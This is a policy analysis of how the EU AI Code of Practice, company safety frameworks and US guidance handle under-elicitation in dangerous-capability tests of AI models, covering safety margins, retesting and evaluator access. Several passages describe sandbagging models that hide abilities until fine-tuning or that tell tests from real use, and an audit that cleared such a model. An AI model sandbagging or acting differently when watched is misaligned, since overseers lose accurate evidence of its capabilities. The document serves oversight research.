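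Before release, the company must send the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report that explains how it elicited and scored the model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is too few to catch many faults. For example, a harness bug that spoils 10% of runs has about a 59% chance of affecting none of the five. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

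### Legal force in December 2026

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk using methods that reflect the state of the art. The law firm AKD explains in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that a company that doesn't follow the Code must show that it complies in another adequate way. Following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the Code, and Meta declined.

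The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Models already on the market when the obligations began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

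The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies with systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about Article 55. But Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July. A team that size can rerun a few important tests, but for most results it will have to rely on what companies send it.

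### How large a safety margin has to be

Under the Code, a company may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and it must apply a safety margin when it makes that judgment. The margin must account for uncertainties such as under-elicitation, improvements after the test, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

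A company could work out a margin from how quickly scores rise with the token budget. The hypothetical hacking model gains 5.4 percentage points with each doubling of its budget. If the safety threshold is 20% and attackers might use four times the tested budget, which is two doublings, the margin has to be 10.8 points, so the model passes only if it scores below 9.2%.

| Tested budget | Score | Result with a 10.8-point margin | Score at four times the budget |
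|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 5.0% | Pass | 15.8% |
| 10 million tokens | 17.5% | Fail | 28.3% |

The model passes the smaller test, but an attacker with 20 million tokens could push its score over the threshold. Protecting against an attacker with 50 million tokens would require a 25-point margin on the smaller test, which is more than the threshold itself, so no score could pass. A margin can allow for modest improvements, but the company still has to run the test at a realistic token budget.

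Past accuracy may be a better guide, because companies can record how much later elicitation raised their earlier models' scores. They should look at the largest increases as well as the average. If five models later gained 2, 4, 5, 6 and 20 points, the average of 7.4 would have been far too small for the model that gained 20.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite when they choose. In the versions they published in 2025, all three recognised that a test might understate a model's abilities, but they dealt with the problem differently.

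Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 called for testing models without the safety training that could hide their abilities. Evaluators had to do at least basic fine-tuning and consider what attackers could gain from a better harness or expert prompting. Anthropic would repeat the full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. To leave a margin, it would informally forecast how much scores would rise before the next round of testing. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around periodic risk reports.

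OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 called for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available harness and the highest settings. It treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. OpenAI promised to allow for that uncertainty but set no margin or date for retesting. Whether the framework called for fine-tuning depended on the access users would have, for example whether OpenAI planned to release the weights.

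Testing a model without fine-tuning when customers won't be able to fine-tune it makes sense for misuse, since criminals who can't fine-tune the model gain nothing from what fine-tuning would reveal. It is a poor rule for sandbagging, because a model that is holding back may reveal its ability only after fine-tuning and could still use that ability after release. The EU Code covers both risks, so a signatory needs a reason for leaving out fine-tuning even when its customers won't have it.

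Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called in general terms for testing models with an appropriate harness and other enhancements. It was more specific about the safety margin, setting an alert threshold below each dangerous level of capability so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level. The company committed to regular testing but set no fixed interval.

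In 2025, three companies took precautions when test results were uncertain. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5's reasoning model, which it treated as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the dangerous level, and responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards.

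In the first two cases, the companies acted as if the model had the ability because they could not rule it out. This is the safer way to treat a doubtful failure, and it makes a weak test less useful to the company. But the company still decides when a result is doubtful.

Companies also differ in what they disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' model reports with Appendix 3.2. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and the results of five attempts in some weapons tests. More recently, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on biological tasks without the usual refusals, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

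GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that companies pay less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. If vetted users get a version with fewer refusals, a test of the ordinary product will underestimate what those users could do.

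### American guidance and the White House accord

The United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In early 2026 the standards institute NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide that companies are not required to follow. NIST's AI testing centre, CAISI, wrote the draft, which lists its aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility. It was open for comment until 31 March.

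In another publication, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks and recommended analysing evaluation results with generalised linear mixed models. These can estimate how an AI model would do on questions beyond those in the test. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, this method estimates ability and difficulty together, but it estimates the difficulty of individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

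The method measures uncertainty better than a plain average, but it can't detect under-elicitation by itself. If every run uses the same weak prompt, the ability estimate will include the prompt's effect, and more questions will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Evaluators can add a term for the test setup, but they will learn only about the setups they try.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Newsday reports that companies can choose whether to take part. In September a coalition of advocates objected to a confidential process and asked Trump to publish the framework behind the order, in a letter released by ARI (2026). Without the framework, outsiders don't know what the government's testers do during that month, so they can't judge whether it is long enough.

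On 29 September the White House published an accord signed by six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The voluntary commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

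The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These commitments cover oversight but include no elicitation standard, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own test plan without asking whether the plan was strong enough. The January standards could close this gap by specifying which attackers the tests must match and with what budget. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

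### Why access is not enough

Shortly before the accord, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to make outside evaluations useful now that leading companies had promised evaluators access to their operations. The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues illustrates the title's point, since testers could examine the models' internal activity and still cleared a sandbagging model for deployment.

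Poor access makes good evidence harder to get. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. They also object that the EU Code asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code lists examples, such as a model's internal activity and its written reasoning, but a company can still argue that a particular test doesn't need them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators now need to see inside models because some models can tell a test from real use.

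Evaluators also need to know what the company chose not to do. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that companies make important decisions, such as when to stop testing, without having to disclose them as decisions, and proposes a public list of them. This criticism is too strong for companies that have signed the Code, because they must keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public has no right to request them.

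The Code requires an independent evaluator to have no financial dependence on the company, which is hard for an auditor to meet when the company hires and pays them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on this issue.

### When a later test overturns the result

The EU Code and the companies' 2025 frameworks differ most in who can check the result and what happens if it turns out to be wrong.

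| Question | EU Code | Company frameworks of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The company must justify to the AI Office that the risk is acceptable | The company decides whether a model has reached a threshold |
| How much effort is enough? | State of the art, and at least what relevant misusers could manage | Different standards at each company |
| Who checks? | Outside evaluators, with exceptions, and the AI Office | Mainly the company, with outside help that varies |
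| What if better elicitation raises the score? | The company updates its report and may have to restrict or withdraw the model | The company reassesses, on its own timetable |

Someone might build a harness that doubles a released model's score on a hacking test. The Code requires the company to update its report if the result seriously undermines its case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include access to new tools, larger computing budgets and better evaluation methods. The update should come within "a reasonable amount of time", which could mean weeks or months. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Withdrawing a model does little good if its weights are already public, so a wide safety margin matters most for open models.

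Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, except when a model's capabilities have not changed. A company would be wrong to claim this exception just because the weights are the same, since better elicitation can raise capability without changing them. The separate rule about better evaluation methods should cover most such cases.

### Cost, endless testing and weak tests

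State-of-the-art testing is expensive, especially for a small company. The Code therefore accepts simpler methods where they can conclusively rule out a risk, lets companies reuse assessments that still apply, and offers smaller firms help from the AI Office. Tokens are a minor expense at AISI's prices, so the main costs are staff time and expertise. Companies can reduce these costs by sharing methods.

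The Code also exempts a model from outside evaluation if it is about as safe as an earlier one. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of light benchmarks, apart from minor differences. A low score caused by poor elicitation could therefore exempt a model from the outside evaluation that would have exposed the error. The Code reduces this danger by requiring proper evaluation methods and a wide margin for measurement error. Having an outsider rerun the light benchmarks would be safer still and should be cheap.

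The Code limits the duty to minimise under-elicitation by referring to the state of the art and to realistic misusers, but it gives no rule for when to stop. It would be reasonable to stop once the evaluators can make METR's closing declaration, that they know of no easy way to raise the score dramatically. A company could also set a numerical rule, such as doubling the token budget until the last doubling adds less than one point. If it ran out of money first, it would report that the score was still rising and widen the margin.

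The hardest problem is that a low score can let a company release a model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Fines and outside evaluators counter this incentive, but a company may still prefer not to look for bad news after release, when a higher score could force it to withdraw a product. The Code makes bad news harder to avoid by requiring the company to give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. By comparison, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.
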